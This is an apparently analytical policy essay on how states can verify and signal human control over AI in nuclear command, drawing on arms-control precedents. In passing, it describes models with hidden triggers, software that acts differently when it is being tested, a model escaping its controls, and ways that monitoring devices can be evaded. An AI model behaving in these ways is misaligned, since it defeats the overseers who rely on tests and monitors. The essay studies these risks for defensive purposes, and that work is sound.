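A state can summarise the evidence from a fail-safe review without revealing how its systems are designed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants these reviews to be independent, which normally means independent of the military commands that run the systems. But the reviewers still work for the state and hold its security clearances, so a rival has to trust that they are honest.

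The United States has ordered more than one review of its nuclear safeguards. A panel chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, completed one in 1992. Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022, and that year's Nuclear Posture Review announced an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, command systems and warning networks. Both the order and the announcement are public, but the government does not appear to have published the findings. Other countries therefore know that the United States decided to look for faults, but not whether it found any that involved AI or what it did about them.

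Washington could say more at little risk by naming the reviewers, publishing the questions it gave them, and reporting how many of their recommendations it has carried out. For example, it might report that the reviewers made 40 recommendations, of which it has completed 34 and is working on six. An enemy could do little with those numbers, though a description of the six unfinished recommendations would help it far more.

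In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews that take AI into account, in every country with nuclear weapons. Earlier reviews assumed that engineers could test the technology adequately, and it warns that this may no longer be true. It adds that AI can affect nuclear decisions from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information environment. A review limited to launch equipment would miss these influences.

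Such a review would be hard to staff. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. The tabletop exercise showed how this can confuse a discussion, because technical players used "explainability" to mean a set of methods for analysing a model, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. A review team that used the word in both senses could approve a system that no officer on duty can question.

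The proposal's main strength is that each country benefits from its own review even if no rival believes the summary. A state does not have to wait for an agreement or give foreigners access. China, for example, could review its warning network for its own safety and decide afterwards what to publish. The weakness is that a government can use a favourable summary as publicity. A summary that admits some problems is more believable, because a state that only wanted to look good would have left them out.

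### What the United States told others about its locks

The coded locks on nuclear weapons are called permissive action links. The United States developed them around 1960, after members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons with little to stop a pilot from taking off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

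In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. He apparently hoped Moscow would hear about them and consider something similar. Washington had a selfish reason to share the idea, because a Soviet officer who launched without orders would have hit American cities. Describing the principle did not help anyone defeat an American lock.

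Washington was more cautious about sharing the technology itself. China reportedly asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving the locks to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001 but had decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistan worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States instead provided other help with nuclear security, such as training and equipment for guarding sites.

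This history suggests that states should share safety ideas freely but rarely share the engineering behind them. A state that has found a good way to keep AI advice away from launch equipment could publish the principle and let rivals build their own version. Rivals would trust a device they had built themselves more than one supplied by an enemy, and they would not need to reveal anything in return.

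Disclosing a safeguard does not prove that anyone uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the lock codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews could launch without delay. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, foreign governments could have known exactly how the locks worked and still overestimated the protection they gave. A rule that lets officers reject AI advice could fail in the same way if their commanders expect them always to follow it.

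### Talking in private

Some evidence is safer to share with one government than with the whole world. The five recognised nuclear powers have met since 2009 to discuss doctrine and ways to reduce nuclear risk, and in 2015 they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Adding an entry for "human control" would respond to Russia's complaint that the phrase has no agreed meaning. The group is less suitable for sensitive details, because anything disclosed to Britain there is also disclosed to Russia. It also excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

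Unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, bring together scholars and retired officials who can speak more freely because they do not commit their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since 2019, and its participants have compiled a glossary of AI terms. Such a group can find out whether a disclosure would reassure the other side before a government makes it. American participants might ask Chinese participants whether a list of functions that don't use AI would matter to China, or whether China would care more about how long American leaders have to decide. The answers are only indirect evidence, since few participants know how their own country's warning software works.

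Hotlines are for urgent messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording would cover a poisoned data feed quite well. The two sides could confirm this in an exchange of letters, without negotiating a new treaty.

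A message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. The other side has to answer, too. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

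Governments have also planned more ambitious arrangements. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. The centre would have let each side compare its alarms with the other's, which no declaration about AI can do. Political disputes delayed it, and it never opened.

### The incident channel agreed in September 2026

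The newest channel between the United States and China came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same sentence but wrote "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and scheduled an exchange for November.

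Neither sentence mentions nuclear weapons or armed forces, and neither defines an incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in November as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This suggests the main concern is the powerful general models that companies build. A company's model escaping its controls would presumably count as an incident, but a military program mistaking a satellite launch for a missile might not.

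The channel's origins suggest the same thing. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues shortly before the visit. The American official who has explained the channel in public is the Treasury Secretary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A fault in nuclear warning software could fall under either arrangement or neither, and an officer with ten minutes to act should not have to work out which one applies.

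The channel does not seem to be in use yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

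Researchers at IAPS describe a similar idea in logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a lightweight but formal mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents and share information. This combination makes sense for nuclear systems. The states would agree in advance who may send a message, who must receive it and how soon they must reply. The message could be short. It might give the time of the fault, whether nuclear forces have changed their alert level, and the name of an officer to call. These details would not show the other side how to cause the fault again.

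The threshold for sending a message is harder to set. If a warning network produced 1,000 false tracks a year and the state reported them all, the rival would learn the network's error rate and soon stop reading the messages. If the state reported only alarms that reached its leader, years might pass without one, and the staff at both ends would lose practice. A reasonable middle course would be to report any software fault that changed the alert level of nuclear forces or that the rival's sensors might have noticed, and to send a weekly test message to keep the line working.

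A hostile state could misuse the channel by reporting a fault to explain away preparations for an attack. The recipient should therefore treat a message as one more piece of evidence and keep its own sensors running. Even a dishonest message would leave a record that the sender might later have to explain.

The two governments have at least one subject to discuss through the channel. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The governments could start by defining an incident as any case in which software in a nuclear or warning system acted without human involvement.

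## Checking the promise: verification methods and their limits

A rival can check a promise about missiles largely by counting them. Satellites photograph the silos, inspectors measure the missiles, and another expert who repeats the measurement should get the same result. AI has no equivalent test, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A computer also looks the same from outside whether it schedules repairs or ranks targets, and a technician can swap its software in minutes. Computers in nuclear command systems are also in buildings that few foreigners will enter.

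### Distinguishability and integration

Two properties of a technology strongly affect whether states can check limits on it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to inspect closely, but high integration makes this dangerous for the inspected state because an inspector checking one item might see many unrelated secrets.

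The same technology can become easier to check over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were kept in silos, while larger space rockets were launched from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

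| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles since about 1970: treaties, at first without inspections | Warships and tanks: treaties that rely on intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: years of talks and no treaty |

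Nuclear fuel plants can also make material for bombs, but states let inspectors in because the visits reveal little else about their armed forces. International inspectors now monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have been harder to verify. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was not such a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could expose too many other secrets.

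AI in general belongs in the same category as anti-satellite weapons. In nuclear command, a rival would also have to distinguish forbidden military software from permitted military software. For example, a program that estimates the deaths from each strike needs only a small change to rank the strikes.

Warning and advice software shares sensors, networks and staff with conventional forces, so an inspector who traced its data would also learn a lot about those forces. The equipment that launches a missile from a silo is more like a fuel plant because it has one purpose and a known location. A promise about launch orders should therefore be easier to check than one about warning or advice.

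When states cannot check what a rival possesses, they can sometimes limit what it does and watch for violations. But they learn of a violation only after the damage is done, which is far too late if the violation is a nuclear launch. They therefore have to look for evidence in drills, false alarms and other peacetime activity.

### The detargeting agreement of 1994

The closest precedent for a promise about nuclear software is an agreement about where missiles are aimed. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* recounts that Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin discussed the idea at their Vancouver summit in April 1993. Their defence ministries then worked on it for several months. On 14 January 1994 the two presidents announced in Moscow that they would "detarget" their strategic missiles by 30 May. In their declaration, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994),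 they presented this as a break with almost fifty years in which each side's everyday nuclear operations had treated the other as an enemy.

A long-range missile can fly to any of several targets stored in its launch system's computers. Until 1994, the United States normally kept its missiles set to targets from its war plans. The White House (1994) explained that three of the four American missile types, the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper, would now contain no target. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance computer aligned, so crews would set it to a patch of open ocean. The White House could say only that Moscow had described its measures for Russian missiles as comparable.

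Reporters noticed the agreement's weakness the same day. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994), one asked how long it would take to aim a missile back at its old target, and an official said it would take minutes. The agreement would not be verified. Asked whether the Russians had objected to verification, the official replied, "No, the issue didn't really come up." The official compared the agreement to the unverified cuts of 1991 and 1992, but those had at least involved moving or destroying weapons.

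The fullest public account of the Russian side came three years later from Bruce Blair, the former launch officer. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told Congress that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. He said the General Staff could restore those targets on every silo-based missile in ten seconds, through a computer network called Signal-A. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, he added, whereas an American one would land in the ocean. Blair based this on his own research and acknowledged that nobody could be sure what Russia had done.

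If Blair was right, two countries made the same promise but only one became less dangerous to the other, because their missiles behaved differently when something went wrong, which the declaration did not cover. A promise about nuclear AI should therefore specify what the software does after a fault, a restart or a lost connection, as well as how operators set it in normal use.

The agreement also tempted President Clinton to claim too much. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, counted at least 130 occasions on which Clinton said that Russian missiles no longer pointed at Americans. Yet *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (Weldon, 1997), delivered at a hearing, quotes a July 1996 letter in which Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, wrote that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". In June 1997, Weldon proposed requiring the president to certify whether the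 United States could verify detargeting, how long Russia would need to reverse it, and where an accidentally launched missile would go. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the Democrat Ronald Dellums agreed with Weldon's concern, and his main objection was that no president could certify such things.

In May 1997, Yeltsin briefly seemed to offer a much stronger promise when he unexpectedly announced at a ceremony in Paris that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected this to a promise not to aim missiles at those countries (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*, 1997). The corrected promise only required changing the missiles' target settings, whereas removing warheads would have taken weeks of work that satellites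 might have seen.

Supporters of detargeting argued that it had symbolic value and made an accident less dangerous. According to Blair's evidence, it reduced the danger only from American missiles. It did have symbolic value, mostly because officers from the two sides prepared for it by explaining to each other in detail how they would reset their missiles. The American official called that "astonishing". Similar talks about how each side's warning software handles faults would be useful even if neither side could check the other's answers.

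### Intelligence and open sources

The simplest method doesn't require permission from the state being checked. A rival lists the signs a forbidden system would leave, such as contracts, job advertisements, new data links, tests and the departure of human analysts. It then looks for them with satellites, intercepted communications, public records and human sources, and compares what it finds with what the state has declared.

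This works best against large programmes. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that powerful ones would need extensive testing that a state would struggle to hide. Outsiders have also learned surprising details about nuclear command. For example, Blair described a Soviet link, developed and tested in the 1980s, that would have let political leaders launch some missiles directly, without the General Staff.

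Many arms control agreements forbid the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. An agreement on nuclear AI could include the same rule and add, for example, a ban on staging fake shifts at warning centres.

Intelligence is much worse at showing that something does not exist than that it does. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a forbidden program, and that a year of spying would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the program if it existed. If the year turns up nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that the hard part of giving substance to the American and Chinese statements is learning how each military uses AI, which both keep secret.

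### Observed exercises

An exercise can reveal how fast a command system works and what role people play in it. Blair testified that the United States had watched Russia practise launch on warning many times. The whole procedure took 15 minutes, including three or four to detect an attack and another three or four for leaders to decide. If Russia had promised that its leaders would have at least five minutes to deliberate, those exercises would have been evidence that it was not ready to keep the promise.

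A state could also invite observers to a drill and let them draw the scenario from a sealed set and time each step. The observers could ask the state to cut the link to its leadership during the drill. If the system then prepared a launch by itself, that would violate a promise never to treat silence as an order.

A demonstration may not show visitors how a system would behave in real use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Warning software could similarly have an exercise mode that behaves differently. Some systems are also switched off in peacetime. According to Blair, Russia's General Staff would activate Perimeter only in a crisis, so a visitor who cut the link during an ordinary drill would see nothing unusual.

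### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They suggested checking instead for evidence that a person made each decision. They designed their five-step scheme for remotely operated weapons such as armed drones.

1. The operator and the responsible commander hold physical keys with identity codes, and the weapon will not work without them.
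2. The control console records the data the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design everyone knows, computes a hash of this record and stamps it with the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code.
4. A second box on the weapon receives the hash and notes when the weapon fires.
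5. Inspectors collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records. If an attack looks suspicious, the state hands over the record, and the inspectors check that it still produces the same hash.

The scheme proves that the record has not changed since the time on the stamp, and that a command came before the shot. It reveals no secrets until somebody asks for a record. However, it cannot prove who gave the command, as Gubrud and Altmann concede, and it cannot detect a record that was already false when it was stamped. A state could rig the console so that a machine enters the commands while an officer sits in front of the camera.

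They also thought strategic weapons might need stronger measures. Nuclear weapons almost never fire, so the box on the weapon would have nothing to record. The box would be more useful in a warning centre, where officers could seal a record each time they assessed an alarm or overruled the software.

Two changes would make that safer. The first is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, a rival could guess a short record, such as "false alarm, radar 3", by hashing possibilities until one matched. The second is to have the box produce one hash every hour, whether or not anything has happened, so that the number of hashes doesn't reveal how often the system raises alarms.

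### How many records to check

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) also proposed a quota of random checks, so that inspectors need not wait for a suspicious event. Suppose an officer must assess every alarm, and 5 per cent of the records in a large archive show a breach of this rule. Each randomly chosen record has a 0.95 chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one breach among 20 records is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 records.

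The last column of the table shows a risk to honest states, assuming that a harmless clerical error makes one record in 1,000 look like a breach.

| Records checked | Finds a breach if 5% break the rule | Finds a breach if 1% do | Accuses an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

In the earlier example, a false promise stopped benefiting the state once the chance of exposure passed 25 per cent. If the state broke its rule one time in 20, inspectors would need to read only six records to pass that threshold. If it cheated less often, they would need to read far more, and by 299 records an honest state would face a one in four chance of a false accusation. Inspectors would then need a way to resolve errors before anyone announced a violation.

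The figures also assume that inspectors recognise a breach when they read one. If they miss half the breaches they read, the chance of finding one among 20 records drops from 64 to 40 per cent. The inspectors must choose the sample after the state has handed over the hashes, or the state could alter the records it expected them to read.

Sampling misses undeclared systems. A state that ran forbidden software on a second network would create no records there, and reading every record from the first would not reveal it. There are also no records of real launch decisions to sample, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An archive of drills and false alarms can show that officers follow the rule in ordinary conditions, but a leader could still order them to ignore it when making a real launch decision.

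### Inspecting code on trusted hardware

In principle, the host could let inspectors read the software's source code in a secure room. Both sides would then compile the code on a computer that each had checked, compute the resulting program's hash, and later compare it with the hash of the software on a machine in service. A match would show that the machine was running the program the inspectors had read.

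Gubrud doubts that states would allow this, and adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret, let alone deliberately obscured code. The difficulty depends on the kind of program. Experts can go line by line through a short program that checks a launch code. But a neural network trained on sensor data is mostly a long list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how it will respond to an untested input. Its makers could have trained it to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger.

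A doctored chip could report the correct hash while running a different program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved tasks, including scanning a chip to confirm that its physical layout matches its published design. The host can also change the program after inspectors leave. Inspectors would therefore have to return at short notice or leave sealed equipment behind, and few states would accept a rival's equipment inside a warning centre.

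Code inspection is most promising for small, stable programs close to the launch order and would work poorly for software that a supplier updates every month.

### Zero-knowledge methods

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to nuclear disarmament in 2014, because inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works.

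In their method, the host provides a reference warhead that the inspectors have reason to believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile. The inspectors send neutrons through the reference and through the warhead they want to check. An ordinary detector would produce an image of the design, so the host preloads the detectors with the inverse of the expected image. If the two warheads are the same, the image and its inverse add up to a uniform blank for both, but if they differ, part of an image appears. The inspectors choose which detectors go with which warhead, so the host cannot safely prepare a special set for a fake.

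A state could do something similar for AI. It would hand over a hash of its model and then prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that this exact model gave certain answers to a set of test questions. For example, it might prove that the model refused all 500 requests to recommend a nuclear strike.

The analogy with warhead inspection fails in two ways. Inspectors can tag and follow a warhead, but a proof about one model does not show that the same model is running in the bunker. Zero-knowledge methods protect secrets well, but they need another method to tie the model to the machine. There is also no reference copy of "software that does not recommend strikes" for comparison, so the state can prove only that its model passed particular tests, and the model might fail others. Rivals who chose the test questions could also use the answers to map the model's weaknesses.

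### A switch that software cannot bypass

A state could avoid most questions about software by making the last step of a launch mechanical. The launch circuit would include a switch that a person must close by hand. Inspectors would trace the wiring, confirm that no program could operate the switch, and attach seals that break if anybody opens its cabinet. On later visits they would examine the seals, without needing to know what any computer in the building was doing.

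The switch must be at a point that every launch route passes through, which probably means at the missile. Blair described two ways Russia's General Staff could launch missiles. It could send codes to the crews, who would carry out the launch, or it could launch silo-based missiles remotely from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing the crews. An inspector who checked only the crews' controls would have found people apparently in charge and missed the second route.

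Installing a manually operated switch at every silo would be expensive. A state with 400 silos would need 400 switches and somebody close enough to operate each one, and launching would take longer. Inspectors could not visit a submarine on patrol without learning where it was. If they inspected a silo, they would learn enough about its wiring to make its owner worry about sabotage.

A hand-operated switch also doesn't keep AI out of the earlier stages. A crew can close the switch on a computer's order without knowing that no leader composed it. But the switch is the strongest evidence available for the narrow promise that no machine will launch a weapon by itself, because a secret bypass would require rewiring many sites.

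### Why chip and data-centre checks fit poorly

Since 2025, researchers have published detailed proposals for verifying agreements about advanced AI. Most start from the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes moving nearly all such chips into monitored facilities. It argues that large data centres should be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

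*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips by serial number, look for signs of tampering, and compare the centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A centre that declares 10,000 chips drawing one kilowatt each, including cooling, should use 10 megawatts. If the meter shows 12, inspectors should ask whether there are another 2,000 undeclared chips.

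Baker and colleagues offer the most complete scheme for states to confirm that declared computing work is as described and that nobody is hiding other work. Its six layers could each provide evidence separately. One relies on security features built into chips, and two rely on outside devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technical parts do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expect the chip and device layers to remain open to evasion until research advances.

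Nuclear command software uses too little computing power for most of these methods to detect. The scheme covers thousands of chips running for months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. A finished model that ranks strike options might run on eight chips. In the example above, they would draw eight kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the data centre's power, and in a military bunker the radios and air conditioning would mask that draw. A state could also train the model openly in a civilian data centre for a harmless purpose, then carry a copy into the bunker and adapt it there.

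The rules also differ, because a limit on training can refer to an amount of computing, which a meter can help measure, while a promise about nuclear AI concerns what a model is for. The same chips can run both a permitted warning filter and a forbidden strike planner.

Parts of the work could still apply to nuclear command. A monitoring device that both sides had vetted might sit on a single cable between the warning and launch networks and confirm that no software output crossed it. This is a much smaller task than monitoring a data centre, although a second, unmonitored cable would bypass the device. Whistleblower programmes and interviews carry over most easily because they do not depend on the number of chips. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But a nuclear command programme would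 probably employ few people and choose them for their loyalty.

### Should restraint wait for verification?

Some experts conclude that states will not, or should not, limit themselves until they can check each other. Baker and colleagues argue that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so verification may be crucial to reaching any agreement on AI. They are writing about large-scale AI, but the same reasoning would apply to nuclear software that gave a state a real military edge. Weldon's criticism of detargeting adds a political reason to wait, since an unverified promise can convince the public that a danger has gone when it has not.

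Others think partial checks are enough for limited promises. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several bans without compliance measures, including those on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers. They would begin with a declaration and add detailed limits as understanding improved. Gubrud argues that a serious risk of exposure is enough to deter cheating, because its military benefit is uncertain. Wehsener and colleagues are more pessimistic and see "considerable obstacles" to a full arms control regime for nuclear AI, but they also support limited steps, recommending confidence-building measures in the meantime.

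The disagreement is largely about how much a state would gain by cheating. Dumdum bullets were never likely to decide a war, so that precedent is weak evidence about a technology that might. The gain from cheating on launch decisions looks small, at least for the United States. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, argued on ChinaTalk that removing people from the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He also said that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", including early warning. A government that shares his view would have little reason to break a promise about launch orders, but a strong reason to break a promise not to use AI in early warning.

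A state therefore loses little by being the first to promise that people will stay in charge of launch orders. Keeping that promise makes it less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival cheats. It has much more reason to wait before promising not to use software that ranks strikes. Such software may be useful in a crisis, it can run on a few chips, and none of these methods would reliably detect it. A state can still adopt that rule for its own safety, but its rival should not reduce its own forces in return.

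Weak methods can also be more effective in combination. If intelligence, insiders and observed exercises each had a one in ten chance of exposing a breach, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 27 per cent, slightly above the level that deterred cheating in the earlier example. Their failures would probably not be independent, since a state that hid a system from its own officers would also keep it out of exercises and make it harder for spies to find. A negotiator should look for methods that fail for different reasons, such as a sealed switch at the missile and a protected way for engineers to report a second circuit.

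## Judging another state's signal, in peacetime and in a crisis

Inspections cannot yet verify whether a rival keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons, so a government has to judge the rival's promise to do so from incomplete evidence. A government that believes a false promise may relax while the rival automates, and one that dismisses a sincere promise may automate its own forces in response, giving the rival a reason to do the same.

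Analysts can make both errors less likely by taking the same steps each time:

1. Establish the exact words, who said them and what authority that person has.
2. Compare the accounts that each government gave.
3. Ask what the statement cost the state that made it.
4. Look for behaviour that matches the statement or conflicts with it.
5. Write down in advance what would change the judgement.

The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is a useful test of this procedure because there is little evidence and the two governments described the meeting differently.

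### The words and the speaker

The presidents met for an hour on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, their third meeting of the year, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the business channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview, using "SI", the administration's term for AI:

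- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version covers every military decision but assumes that software will make some of them. The second allows autonomy in minor actions, and the third applies only to the start of an operation. A nuclear launch would fall under all three on any ordinary reading, though Bessent did not name nuclear weapons. The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an officer who only watches a screen. Only the first version might restrict software that filters warnings or ranks strikes.

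Bessent leads US talks with China on AI but has no authority over American forces. He also had a motive to make the agreement sound substantial. He listed it among the trip's major achievements, while Reuters judged in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the trip produced few tangible victories. However, he had raised the subject before the meeting. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that nine days earlier he said he expected the two countries to exchange ideas on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

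### Two accounts of one meeting

The Chinese government published its summary of the meeting, or readout, the same day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi saying the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view and does not record Trump's answer. It does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. China Military, the armed forces' news site, carried the Xinhua text without additions.

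The White House does not appear to have published an agreed text by early December. Its closest publication, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen. According to Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. This supports Bessent's account only in a general way.

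A separate document from the same day does mention nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of a statement in which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement does not mention AI.

| Account | Human involvement in military decisions | Nuclear weapons | AI understanding presented as agreed by both leaders |
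|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent's interview, 20 November | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Chinese readout, 19 November | Not mentioned; AI in general should stay "under human control" | Not named | No |
| Three-power declaration, 19 November | Not mentioned | Named | AI not mentioned |

Beijing's silence is more informative because it had announced AI agreements before. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to use their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The two governments also published nearly identical sentences about the new incident channel. If Xi had made a firm commitment on military decisions in November, Beijing could have announced it in the same way.

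Xi's phrase about human control was not new either. He had used almost the same words in Washington in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang repeated them to American visitors on 23 October. The phrase's appearance in the November readout is therefore poor evidence that the Shenzhen meeting produced anything.

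But Chinese readouts often leave out things that Washington announces, so an omission is not necessarily a denial. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House said China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year, and China did not confirm the figure (Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). China's main readout of that summit also left out rare earths, which the White House had named (CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*).

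Most likely, Xi repeated his general line on human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the exchange as a military commitment. But the leaders may have discussed military decisions, and Beijing may not have wanted to be bound by a published statement. A foreign ministry should plan on the first explanation until China publishes something closer to Bessent's words.

### What the statement cost

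The United States gave up very little with Bessent's remarks, because it had already made a stricter promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. China gave up even less, because automating a major military action would not contradict anything it has published about the Shenzhen meeting. China's 2024 statement with Biden remains the better text to hold it to, because automating a nuclear launch would contradict that statement.

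For a government trying to judge China, the interview is an American report of a Chinese promise, not a signal from China itself. Beijing can learn slightly more from it about the United States, because a member of Trump's cabinet stated the rule in public. Trump's own position was less clear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

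### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to update an estimate when new evidence arrives. Call a state "restrained" if it keeps people in control of nuclear launch decisions. If R means that the state is restrained, U that it is not, and E is the new evidence, then

P(R given E) = P(E given R) × P(R) ÷ [P(E given R) × P(R) + P(E given U) × P(U)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst is 60 per cent confident that a state is restrained, and thinks that 95 per cent of restrained states and 80 per cent of unrestrained ones would declare a policy of human control. Out of 100 such states, 57 restrained and 32 unrestrained ones would make the declaration, so hearing it should raise the analyst's confidence to 57 out of 89, or 64 per cent.

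A costly act, such as fitting hand-operated launch switches that inspectors can examine, is much stronger evidence of restraint. The table assumes that 70 per cent of restrained states would do this, but only 10 per cent of unrestrained ones. Each row starts again from the initial estimate of 60 per cent.

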